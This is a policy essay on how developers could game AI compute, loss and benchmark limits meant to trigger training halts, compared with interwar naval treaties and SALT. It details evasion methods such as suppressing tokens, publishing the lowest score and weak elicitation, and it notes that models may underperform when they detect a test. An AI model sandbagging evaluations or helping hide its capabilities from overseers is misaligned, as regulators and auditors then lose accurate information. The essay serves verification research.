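- Under a limit on pretraining loss, companies go on discovering better algorithms that they may not fully use. Lorica reports the same worry from Anthropic, that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.
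- Under a cap on research compute, the chips themselves are the reserve. A company could move them from serving customers back to research, and progress would spike.
- Under a deployment lag, the reserve consists of models that already exist but that researchers may not yet use.

Larsen and colleagues model the first case as a cap on general capability. Capability stays flat while the cap lasts, then rises steeply once it is lifted, potentially almost to where it would have been without the cap. Pachocki's limit should leave a little less unused progress, because post-training could continue to improve.

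The form of a limit affects how much algorithms improve while it is in force. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year and a limit lasts one year, a company under a loss limit that leaves research alone would have methods three times as efficient when the limit ends. Under Dean and Larsen's cap, if research runs at 58 per cent of its former speed, as estimated earlier, the methods would be about 1.9 times as efficient. The company would get its chips back, but it would still have to make up about five months of lost discoveries.

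The theft that Stein-Perlman warns of is a risk with unused algorithms, but a reserve of chips would be much harder to steal.

Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit. They think an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the extra time gained beforehand, which is useful for alignment and security. Governments might also keep the limits permanently or relax them gradually, which would avoid a sudden jump in progress. But gradual relaxation depends on companies still obeying the limits when they have the most to gain from breaking the agreement.

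### Whether a compute limit can slow the search for better algorithms

If finding better algorithms took large amounts of compute, a single limit on compute could restrain both training and research. How much compute this research needs matters a great deal, because algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress, according to *My picture of the present in AI*.

Many experiments are small. A single H100 at 40 per cent utilisation would finish the largest of Patel and Han's runs (10^19 FLOP) in about seven hours. A limit on individual training runs would not affect work of that size, and no plan to register clusters would detect it.

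Small experiments, however, can understate how much a method helps at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token, might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10^25. Researchers who could test only at the smaller scale might drop the idea. If most important methods behave this way, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, a ban on large runs would also prevent many of the discoveries that would weaken the ban.

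Davidson expects that most of the algorithmic progress companies report would continue on a fixed stock of chips. He guesses that they measure this progress every few months, which is too short a time for growth in their compute to explain much of the gain. He wants companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

A cap on all research compute, enforced by the workload audits that Dean and Larsen propose, would cover small experiments as well as large ones. But it would have to be severe to slow progress much. By Greenblatt's formula, with labour unchanged, slowing a company's progress to a tenth of its former speed would require cutting its research compute to 0.1^(1/0.45), or about 0.6 per cent, of its former level. The formula assumes that researchers can always make up for missing chips with more thought. They can't do so when a method has to be tested in a large run to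 see whether it works, and in that case a much milder cap might be enough.

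## Whether developers can choose or hold down their measured scores

Better algorithms weaken a compute limit even when a developer reports every operation honestly. Limits on loss or test scores have a more basic weakness, because the developer usually picks the test, runs it and publishes the result. Companies normally want their models to look strong, but a company close to a halt trigger would want a strong model to look ordinary.

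### Raising the loss of a good model

Pachocki proposes that developers not train a model whose loss is below an agreed figure. To game this limit, a developer would have to raise the measured loss without making the model worse. That loss depends on the tokenizer, the test text and the training objective, and the developer controls all three unless the rules fix them.

A tokenizer that cuts text into more tokens per word spreads the same total loss over more tokens, which lowers the loss per token. Davidmanheim points out that a naive comparison would therefore place Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. A developer could stay clear of the limit by switching to longer tokens. If it cut a passage with a total loss of 90 into 80 tokens instead of 100, the loss per token would rise from 0.90 to 1.13, even though the model predicted the text no worse.

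O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, makes the same point about vocabulary size, which can greatly change the loss between models of identical capacity. Measuring loss per character removes the problem. Manheim objects that a good-faith proposal would not leave the disadvantaged company to ask for this correction and explain why the rule needs it.

The choice of test text is harder to standardise, because a developer that knows which text the regulator will use can hold down its score by leaving similar material out of its training data. A broad mix of texts makes this more difficult, and Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some evidence that outsiders could assemble one. Ivanov measured the tokenizer-independent loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models. He used three mixes of three datasets each, covering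 web text, code and miscellaneous material, all newer than the models' training data. The three mixes gave closely matching results, but individual datasets agreed less well, so a limit based on a single dataset would be easier to game.

Ivanov also estimated how much models improve without any change in loss. In his sample, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year at constant loss, about 52 per cent of the pace of the best downloadable models (13.3 points). On these figures, a cap on loss would slow progress by at most about half, even if nobody cheated. He is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' unpublished models. We can also learn little about cheating from his sample, since the developers had no reason to raise their models' loss.

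### The model that never writes Z

Larsen, Lifland and Westover's example of a model that never uses the letter "Z" is the clearest case of deliberate sabotage. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, its loss on the first such token is infinite, and so is its average loss over the whole text. The model can still write code or plan an experiment almost as well as before, though with some odd spelling.

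An infinite loss would be obvious, but the trick also works in smaller doses. Suppose a developer trains its model to give a probability of one in a million to some class of tokens that makes up 1 per cent of the test text. Each of those tokens then has a loss of 13.8, and the average rises by about:

0.01 × (13.8 − 0.7) ≈ 0.13

This would raise the loss of OpenAI's unreleased November model from 0.732 to about 0.86, close to that of GPT-4.5, without changing the model's predictions for the other 99 per cent of tokens.

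A developer could also make its model less confident about everything. If the model kept nine-tenths of each probability and spread the remaining tenth evenly over the whole vocabulary, its loss would rise by about 0.1, but it would still rank all possible next words in the same order. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks such changes would have almost no downside for a developer. Stein-Perlman agrees, and thinks it is surely easy to raise loss with only trivial harm to the capabilities that matter.

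Larsen and colleagues accept that it may be unclear whether some changes count as gaming. For example, a company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in words hidden in the middle of a passage, rather than only to predict the next token. There may be good engineering reasons for doing so, but the resulting model might still do badly on a next-token test. A company might also train on data that worsens the loss in a way that is difficult to reverse.

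### What auditors could catch

Larsen and colleagues say that without auditors, a loss limit relies on the companies' good faith. They propose that technically competent auditors read the pretraining code and datasets to look for anything like the missing Z. The auditors might also run an extra round of training to bring out abilities that the company had deliberately hidden. Auditors should be able to undo both tricks in the arithmetic above. An auditor with the model's outputs could restore the evenly reduced probabilities with one simple correction, and a little ordinary training ought to teach the model to use the suppressed tokens again.

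Larsen and colleagues want all companies to use one shared test set. They also expect auditors to notice egregious gaming, after which the companies could tighten the standard. But if an auditor discovers a trick after the training run has finished, the revised standard applies to the next model, and the company already has the model that should have triggered the halt.

Manheim still thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, and there is one strong argument for this view. Pretraining works by reducing loss, so a developer that wants a good model with a high loss has to add something that works against its own training. That addition leaves traces in the code, the data or the engineers' accounts. It may also make the final loss differ from the forecast based on smaller runs, unless the developer used the same trick in those too. A developer that wants a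 low score on a capability test can get one just by not trying very hard.

### Choosing which benchmark result to publish

Developers already choose which benchmark results to publish, though so far they have done so to make their models look better. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. On this website, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let some developers test many private variants and publish only the score they preferred. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released its Llama 4 models.

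The researchers also entered models on the site themselves. Two identical copies of one model scored 17 points apart, and two variants of another scored 38 points apart. The site's operators disputed the paper's simulations of how much developers gain from private testing, but the gap between the identical copies shows that a developer can raise a published score by entering the same model twice and withdrawing the worse result.

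If the scores of equally good variants are normally distributed around their true value with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 scores will on average be about 20 points above the true value, and the worst about 20 points below it. A company subject to a halt trigger could follow the same procedure and publish the lowest score instead of the highest.

The same arithmetic applies to an index of many benchmarks, although averaging reduces the scatter. If the standard deviation were 3 points, the lowest of 27 results would be about 6 points too low. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's estimate that the frontier on its index rises by 16.6 points a year. At that pace, a 6-point error would hide about four months of progress.

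Training on material that resembles the test moves scores further. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Much of that gain probably came from familiarity with the style of question. If a high score would trigger a halt, a developer could lower its score by keeping such material out of the training data, and lose little that it cared about.

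### Ways to get a low score

Weak elicitation is the easiest way to hold a score down and the hardest to prove. A model scores higher with good tools, well-written instructions, repeated attempts and more time to think. An evaluation team with three days and no tools will honestly report a lower score than one with three months and everything the company's own researchers use. People outside the company could not easily tell whether managers had allowed too little time on purpose.

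A developer can also test a weaker version of the model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from poor to strong results in a mathematics competition through reinforcement learning, so a test before that training would have missed most of its ability. A company might also test a version that refuses dangerous requests and keep an unrestricted one for its own staff. The refusals would make the result meaningless for a trigger meant to detect what the model can do.

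Old tests can also understate progress. If a company kept reporting a benchmark its models had nearly solved, its scores would barely rise even as the models improved. This can happen without any bad intent, because evaluators are struggling to keep up, as Kinniment and colleagues found for the abilities that matter in AI research. A rule that named particular benchmarks would go out of date within months, but if the company could choose them, it would have an incentive to pick ones its models had already nearly solved.

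A company can also delay a test until the score would come too late to halt training. If a rule requires tests only before a model's public release, the company can finish the training run and let its own researchers use the model for months without a score. Models may also underperform when they detect a test, even if the developer did not intend it.

A company can sometimes make its score look lower just by choosing how to word it. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private figures to calculate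 an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

An honest company could have chosen either wording, but if a halt began at a factor of two, that choice could decide whether training continued. Anthropic does have an early warning threshold for models that speed up AI research. METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

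### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The review was part of the closest examination of these numbers that any outsider has published. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

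Anthropic gave METR measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each area of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of this access as "unprecedented". Anthropic could still decline individual requests. Brinsa adds that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

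METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier study, its first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator can use the models to check whether a score is too low and the internal records to see which results a company left out, but would need both at the same time to rule out both problems.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier pace. METR's main measurement used Anthropic's AECI scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models.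 Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of them fitted about equally well.

That range is a serious problem for a trigger, because a halt set to begin at 1.5 times the earlier pace would have started under some of these analyses and not under others. A company allowed to choose its own method could pick one that kept it below the threshold and defend the choice in good faith. The parties would need to agree on the method before anyone saw the data, and they might still choose the wrong one.

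The published evidence also depends on which models METR included. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. However, when METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If poor elicitation made the earlier scores too low, the recent rise looks steeper than it was.

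Evidence from staff is even easier to shape. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised its use of an employee survey, which it found gave little information about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, and METR's concerns included how the questions were framed.

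### The redactions

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to state whether a finding depended significantly on them. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

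Those rights make it difficult for a company to remove inconvenient evidence silently, but they don't let readers check whether the remaining evidence gives a fair picture. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up.

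Mowshowitz thinks METR published only the part of its argument it was allowed to, and that the evidence it had to withhold is stronger. He supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for that evidence. A subpoena would give it to a government with legal power over the company, which is more than any voluntary assessment offers. It would be less useful to a foreign rival deciding whether to halt its own training.

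### What an outsider would need to rule out selection

The best protection against selective reporting is a complete record of the tests. If a company had to register each evaluation before running it, an auditor could compare the list with the published results and ask about any that were missing. The job logs in Dean and Larsen's compute audit would help, because evaluations also run on chips. If a company registered one test and ran 27, the log would show 26 runs that the company hadn't registered.

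Somebody other than the company would also have to choose the tests, keep some of them secret, and replace them as models improved. O'Shei argues that the tests should measure what a model does in an isolated environment, including whether it completes tasks and stays within its permissions. He prefers such tests to loss, which cannot show what an agent will do once it has credentials for another system.

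To detect weak elicitation, evaluators need the model, the tools the company's researchers use, and at least as much computing power per task. They also need permission to train the model further, as Larsen and colleagues propose for loss. A large jump in the score after a little extra training would suggest that the original score was too low. No jump would be weaker evidence that the score was accurate, since the evaluators might be less skilled than the company's staff.

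Evaluators can also check that the tested model is the one the company uses. MIRI's *Summary* of research on verifying international agreements suggests running evaluations inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The hardware could confirm that the model's weights match those in training or deployment, which would expose a weaker substitute. MIRI warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. It adds that evaluation is still an immature science, and that models are improving faster than evaluators can learn to test them.

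Evaluators would also have to know when to test. METR recorded the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which places unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. A rule could require a full evaluation before that date and shorter ones at fixed points during training. Otherwise a company could use a model for AI research before reporting its score.

Reviewers will always depend on the company for some facts, and it helps to have those facts in writing. In an earlier review, METR (2025) asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions behind METR's assessment. With a checklist, a company hiding a problem would have to lie in writing rather than just leave the problem out. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

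Anthropic's planned embedded evaluators would be in a stronger position because they would be there continuously and could see tests that the company ran but did not publish. Anthropic says they will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. Their independence would depend on who paid them and whether the company could remove them.

They would also need the right to publish, without the company's consent, whether the model had reached the trigger. There is a precedent for this, since METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. A domestic regulator could probably act on such a finding, but a rival government would want its own evaluator inside the company. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help competitors move faster, and that concern applies most strongly to a rival government's evaluator.

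## Counting rules in the interwar naval treaties

Rival governments have agreed to a measured limit before without letting in each other's inspectors. In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited their warships mainly by weight. Treaties signed in London in 1930 and 1936 revised the rules. Weight was a proxy for fighting power, much as compute is for capability, and naval designers tried most of the kinds of gaming open to an AI developer.

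### What a ton of warship meant

A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, so navies measure its size by displacement, in tons. This weight falls as the crew burn fuel and fire shells, so parties to a limit in tons need to agree on what is on board when they measure a ship.

According to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, the obvious way to measure a ship's displacement was to include some fraction of its fuel, water, ammunition and provisions. The American delegates objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific. If the rule had counted full fuel tanks, a long-range 10,000-ton cruiser carrying 2,500 tons of fuel would have had 7,500 tons left for hull, engines, guns and armour, while a short-range one carrying 1,000 tons of fuel would have had 9,000.

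The compromise was standard displacement. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), defines it as the weight of a ship fully manned and ready for sea, with all its ammunition and stores, but "without fuel or reserve feed water on board" (feed water supplies the boilers). A long-range ship was still somewhat weaker for its tonnage because it needed bigger tanks, but excluding fuel reduced the handicap.

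No ship ever sailed in this condition, so nobody could measure the figure directly on a ship at sea. The rule also gave designers a reason to move weight into the categories it left out. A commenter on the blog post says American designers reclassified half of one cruiser class's ammunition storage as an emergency reserve. The blog's author adds that a navy could keep a ship's anti-torpedo tanks dry most of the time so that the liquid did not count. Neither gives a source, but both tricks resemble publishing synthetic data to remove it from a compute total.

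### A class with no total

The Washington treaty set these main limits:

| Type of ship | Limit on each ship | Limit on each navy's total |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons, or 33,000 for up to two ships; 8-inch guns | 135,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, 60,000 each for France and Italy |
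| Cruisers and smaller warships | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | None |

With a few exceptions, the parties also promised to start no battleships for ten years.

The treaty set no limit on total cruiser tonnage because Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted. The dispute grew so heated that the negotiators gave up on a total and limited only individual ships, basing the limits on the British Hawkins class.

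Navies then competed in cruisers, which had no limit on total tonnage, and the maximum size allowed for each ship became the standard. U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) described the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns as a type "no navy could subsequently afford to be without", though nothing in the European navies' war experience justified it. According to Pen & Sword's description of its book *Warships After London*, France and Japan took particular advantage of the missing limit, in submarines as well as cruisers, to make up for their smaller battleship allowances.

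Navies could do this without breaking the rules. The first American ship of the type, Pensacola, lawfully carried ten 8-inch guns on 9,100 tons. Japan's Myōkō class had the same number of slightly smaller guns but displaced 11,633 tons, which also broke the limit on each ship's tonnage.

The London treaty of 1930 closed this gap for the three largest navies. Its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, divides cruisers by the size of their guns and gives each group a total:

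| | United States | Britain and the Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 tons, at most 18 ships | 146,800 tons, at most 15 ships | 108,400 tons, at most 12 ships |
| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |

Destroyers and submarines also received totals. France and Italy did not accept this part of the treaty, so their cruisers stayed uncapped.

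### Ships small enough not to count

The Washington treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so a smaller one would not count against a navy's carrier allowance. Japan started building such a ship, Ryūjō, in November 1929. It was designed to displace about 7,900 tons, with one hangar and no armour. During construction the navy doubled its planned number of aircraft to 48 and added a second hangar on top of the first.

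The exemption ended before the ship was finished. In April 1930 the London treaty redefined a carrier as any warship built exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement", so Ryūjō counted. It was also top-heavy. The navy had to add ballast and strengthen the hull, and by 1936 the ship displaced 10,400 tons, more than the threshold it was designed to stay under.

The same London treaty introduced an exemption for surface warships of 600 tons or less. Kobayashi's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, a case study by an engineer at Yokohama National University, describes how Japan used it. The navy had planned some 1,000-ton destroyers, but its total tonnage allowance was too small for them. It instead ordered the Chidori class of torpedo boats, meant to do a small destroyer's job on less than 600 tons. Each had a design displacement of 527 tons, three 12.7-centimetre guns, four torpedo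 tubes and a top speed of 30 knots.

After launching the first boat, the builders found that it was 30 tons heavier than planned and that its centre of gravity was 30 centimetres too high. On trials it rolled more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn. They added bulges to the sides and judged the class fit for service. On 12 March 1934 the third boat, Tomozuru, capsized in rough seas near Sasebo while carrying all its torpedoes but little fuel or water to keep it steady. A hundred of the crew died.

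The Chidori class was lawful, since the boats stayed below 600 tons even with the extra weight, but it largely failed as an attempt at gaming. The boats were unstable, and making them stable took away much of the fighting power that Japan had gained through the exemption. After the navy rebuilt them, they had smaller guns, a top speed of 28 knots and a range of 1,600 nautical miles instead of 3,000. Japan also reviewed the stability of its whole fleet.

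Japan's next class of torpedo boats, the Ōtori class, displaced 840 tons. Building them under the exemption was evasion, and it was easy to hide because the treaty required navies to report each new cruiser, destroyer or submarine to the other parties, but not exempt vessels. An American identification sheet from June 1943 still listed the Chidori and Ōtori classes together at 527 to 595 tons (Division of Naval Intelligence, 1943). An exemption from a compute count would have the same weakness if it also freed small runs or small clusters from reporting, because nobody would check whether they stayed small.

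### Guns that could be replaced later

The division of cruisers in 1930 into those with guns larger than 6.1 inches and those with smaller guns gave designers another way around the limits. Japan could have no more than twelve cruisers of the first kind, but it could still build more of the second. It built the four Mogami-class cruisers with fifteen guns each, of exactly 6.1 inches. Navypedia, an online warship reference, reports that the designers planned from the start that the triple turrets could be quickly replaced with twin 8-inch ones. The navy began replacing them in 1939, which made the ships heavy cruisers with ten 8-inch guns each.

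By then the treaties no longer bound Japan, so rearming the ships did not violate them. The Washington treaty forbade governments to prepare merchant ships for heavy guns in peacetime, apart from some stiffening of the decks, but it had no similar rule for warships, which posed the same problem. Japan also exploited this omission with the Chitose class of seaplane tenders, which it designed for easy conversion into aircraft carriers.

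A halt that covered only the last stage of training would allow a form of overhang. A developer could finish the earlier stages and prepare for the last one, then complete a more dangerous model soon after the agreement ended.

Japan also falsely declared the Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons. The design had already reached 9,500 tons in 1931, and the finished ships displaced about 11,000. A rival might have guessed this from their guns, armour and speed, which were not achievable at the declared weight. The same reasoning supports investigating an AI model that performs unusually well for its reported compute.

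### False declarations

The Italian cruiser Gorizia, of the Zara class, displaced 11,712 tons, about 17 per cent over the Washington treaty's limit of 10,000. Germany was not a party to that treaty, but in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 it accepted a fleet of 35 per cent of British strength and undertook to follow the general rules on ship size. It declared the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons, but the ship displaced about 41,000, or about 17 per cent more.

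Excesses of this size can change the balance between two navies. Japan's negotiators in Washington had calculated that Japan needed 70 per cent of the American battleship tonnage to win in the western Pacific, but had to settle for 60. A navy that had 60 per cent on paper but built every ship 17 per cent overweight would have about 70.

The treaties gave governments almost no way to check what the others reported. Each party had to send the others the standard displacement, waterline length, beam and average draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline) of its new battleships and carriers. After 1930 it had to send similar details for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. No party had the right to board another's ships, weigh them or see their plans. A thorough inspection would have shown a rival the armour and internal layout, which navies kept secret for the same reason that Anthropic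 gave for its redactions.

An observer in a harbour could measure length and beam fairly well, but not the draught in standard condition. Gorizia was 179.6 metres long at the waterline and 20.62 metres wide. If the hull filled about 70 per cent of that rectangle, each extra centimetre of draught in seawater would support:

179.6 × 20.62 × 0.7 × 0.01 × 1.025 ≈ 26.6 metric tons

Gorizia's excess of 1,712 tons, or about 1,740 metric tons, would therefore have pushed it about 65 centimetres deeper. But the difference between the ship's standard and full loads, mostly fuel, changed its draught by about a metre, so an observer who saw it sitting low in the water could not tell whether the cause was illegal armour or just fuel. The blog estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent by reporting a false draught, and that anything larger would be increasingly obvious.

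The ships fit that estimate fairly well, except for the smallest:

| Ship or class | Declared or permitted tonnage | Real tonnage | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexington class | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% |
| Gorizia | 10,000 | 11,712 | 17% |
| Bismarck | 35,000 | about 41,000 | 17% |
| Mogami class | 8,500 | about 11,000 | 29% |
| Ōtori class | 600 | 840 | 40% |

Spying did not make up for the lack of inspectors. In October 1942 the Division of Naval Intelligence (1942) estimated that a Japanese cruiser, whose guns and official tonnage of 8,500 match the Mogami class, displaced 14,000 tons. American analysts knew by then that the official figure was false, but their own estimate was probably too high, and their estimate for the Ōtori class was much too low.

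### A clause stretched to fit

The United States justified the excess tonnage of its carriers Lexington and Saratoga by its reading of the treaty. The treaty allowed it to convert two unfinished battlecruisers into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, but designers could not make effective carriers at that weight. Another clause let navies add up to 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against air and submarine attack, and the United States took the position that this also applied to the new carriers. It kept them on its books at 33,000 tons "with an asterisk", as Naval Gazing puts it.

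The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga weighed 36,000 tons each, more than the 35,000 tons the Washington Naval Treaty allowed for a new battleship. The United States officially listed them at 33,000 tons each, which left it 6,000 more tons of its carrier allowance to use.

A dispute over older battleships ended the same way. As gun ranges increased, navies wanted to raise these ships' guns to a steeper angle to fire farther. The treaty restricted changes to the main guns. American officials at first thought this ruled out the alteration, but the British did not, and the Americans later adopted the British reading. No court or commission existed to settle such questions, so a navy that kept to the stricter reading would have fallen behind. A compute rule that left developers to interpret "capabilities work" would put the most careful company in a similar position.

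### Rivals outside the treaty

A limit among members is much less attractive if non-members can build freely. The 1930 treaty let Britain, Japan or the United States raise its own totals if construction by an outside power threatened its security, and the other two could then increase theirs proportionately.

By the time of the second London conference, Japan and Italy were no longer willing to join, so only the United States, France and Britain with its Commonwealth signed the treaty of March 1936. Its text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, replaces the limits on total tonnage with tighter limits on individual ships. The parties agreed to build no more cruisers with 8-inch guns before 1943 and to limit new light cruisers to 8,000 tons. They also banned new battleships of less than 17,500 tons. This left such a wide gap between the biggest cruiser and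 the smallest battleship that a navy could no longer move from one class to the other by adding a few hundred tons.

The new treaty also required much earlier and fuller reports. A party had to send the others a ship's particulars, including its planned speed, horsepower and armament, at least four months before starting construction. Those extra figures made it easier to check whether a declared weight was plausible, though the party building the ship still supplied them.

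The 1936 London treaty had two provisions for countries that stayed outside it. It lowered the limit on battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would return automatically to 16 if any signatory of the Washington treaty had not accepted the lower one by April 1937. A broader escalator clause applied if a non-member authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits. Any party could then tell the others which limits it wished to exceed and why. The parties would consult, and after three months each could exceed the limits unless they had agreed otherwise. In 1938 they raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons, after Japan refused to say whether it was building anything larger than 35,000.

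The clause made staying in the treaty less risky, since no member had to keep to the limits while a rival built bigger ships. But it also let a government outside the treaty loosen the limits for every member, as Japan did by keeping silent. A conditional halt in AI training with a similar clause would need agreed evidence of what outsiders were doing, or suspicion alone could end it. Germany's agreement with Britain instead kept the 35 per cent ratio whatever other powers built. If they built on an exceptional scale, Germany could only ask Britain to examine the situation with it.

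### What the treaties held back

The ban on starting battleships held up far better than the limits on tonnage. The Washington treaty banned new ones until November 1931, and the 1930 treaty extended the ban to the end of 1936. France and Italy did not use their right to start a few during the first ten years. Apart from two that the Washington treaty expressly allowed Britain to build, the largest navies laid down no battleships for about fifteen years, although the United States and Japan had both been planning major new fleets before the ban.

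A rule against starting a battleship is easier to police than a rule limiting its weight. Battleships took years to build, and an observer who saw one under construction could detect a violation without knowing the ship's exact displacement. A developer training a frontier model in a known data centre that was supposed to be shut could be detected in much the same way. Cold War arms control treaties relied on a similar advantage when they counted missile launchers.

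Historians and critics disagree about how much credit the treaties deserve. Hone (1979), in *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy*, says the treaty was meant to give each signatory enough force to defend itself while making victory so uncertain that none would risk war. Japan took that risk in December 1941, five years after the treaty had expired. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025) considers it unfair to judge an arms treaty by its failure to prevent a world war, and says the naval historian John Jordan makes a strong case that this one achieved its limited aims. Naval Gazing (2019) also rejects the charge that the treaties were ineffective, though it accepts that cheating was extensive.

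The agreement also served the parties' interests, which probably did more to sustain it than any rule about measurement. Britain was nearly bankrupt after the First World War, and the American government wanted to save money. Japan was allowed 60 per cent of the American battleship tonnage with an economy 18 per cent as large, so its navy would have done worse in an open race, even though it resented the ratio. When Japan decided that the limits no longer suited it, it withdrew as the treaty allowed.

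The stop badly damaged Britain's private battleship builders, who had little to do for most of fifteen years. Admiral David Beatty, one of Britain's delegates in Washington, had wanted to keep building at a slower pace.

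## Counting rules in Cold War arms treaties

The naval treaties depended on tonnages that each government reported about its own ships. The United States and the Soviet Union had satellites by the time they began to limit nuclear weapons, so they chose to count objects that a satellite could see. Their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led to the 1972 Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I. The two sides verified compliance entirely by satellite, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022), and each promised not to interfere with the other's verification.

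### Launchers and the warheads on them

SALT I counted launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes from which missiles are fired. A government can keep spare missiles in a warehouse, but a silo takes a long time to dig and cannot be moved. The agreement barred both countries from starting new fixed silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972 (*1972 SALT I*, 1972). According to a US government account reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the United States could go from 656 submarine tubes to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only by dismantling older launchers under agreed procedures.

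The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries were developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile strike several targets. The American Minuteman III carried three warheads. Between 1973 and 1976 the Soviet Union deployed versions of its SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 missiles with multiple warheads (Evernden and Marsh, 1987, *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*), and the SS-18 could carry up to ten. By American estimates, the US strategic arsenal, including bomber weapons, grew from roughly 5,700 warheads in 1972 to 9,200 in 1979, while the Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 2,500 to 5,000.

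The United States had begun deploying missiles with multiple warheads in 1970, before the launcher limit, so the limit didn't cause the growth in warheads, but it didn't stop it either. Warheads per launcher could increase under that limit, just as algorithmic efficiency can increase under a compute limit.

SALT I also banned converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the parties never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The United States declared that it would count as heavy any missile significantly larger than the largest light missile then in service. The Soviet Union did not accept this definition and replaced many of its light SS-11 missiles with the much more powerful SS-19. Critics in Washington called this cheating, though it violated only the American definition.

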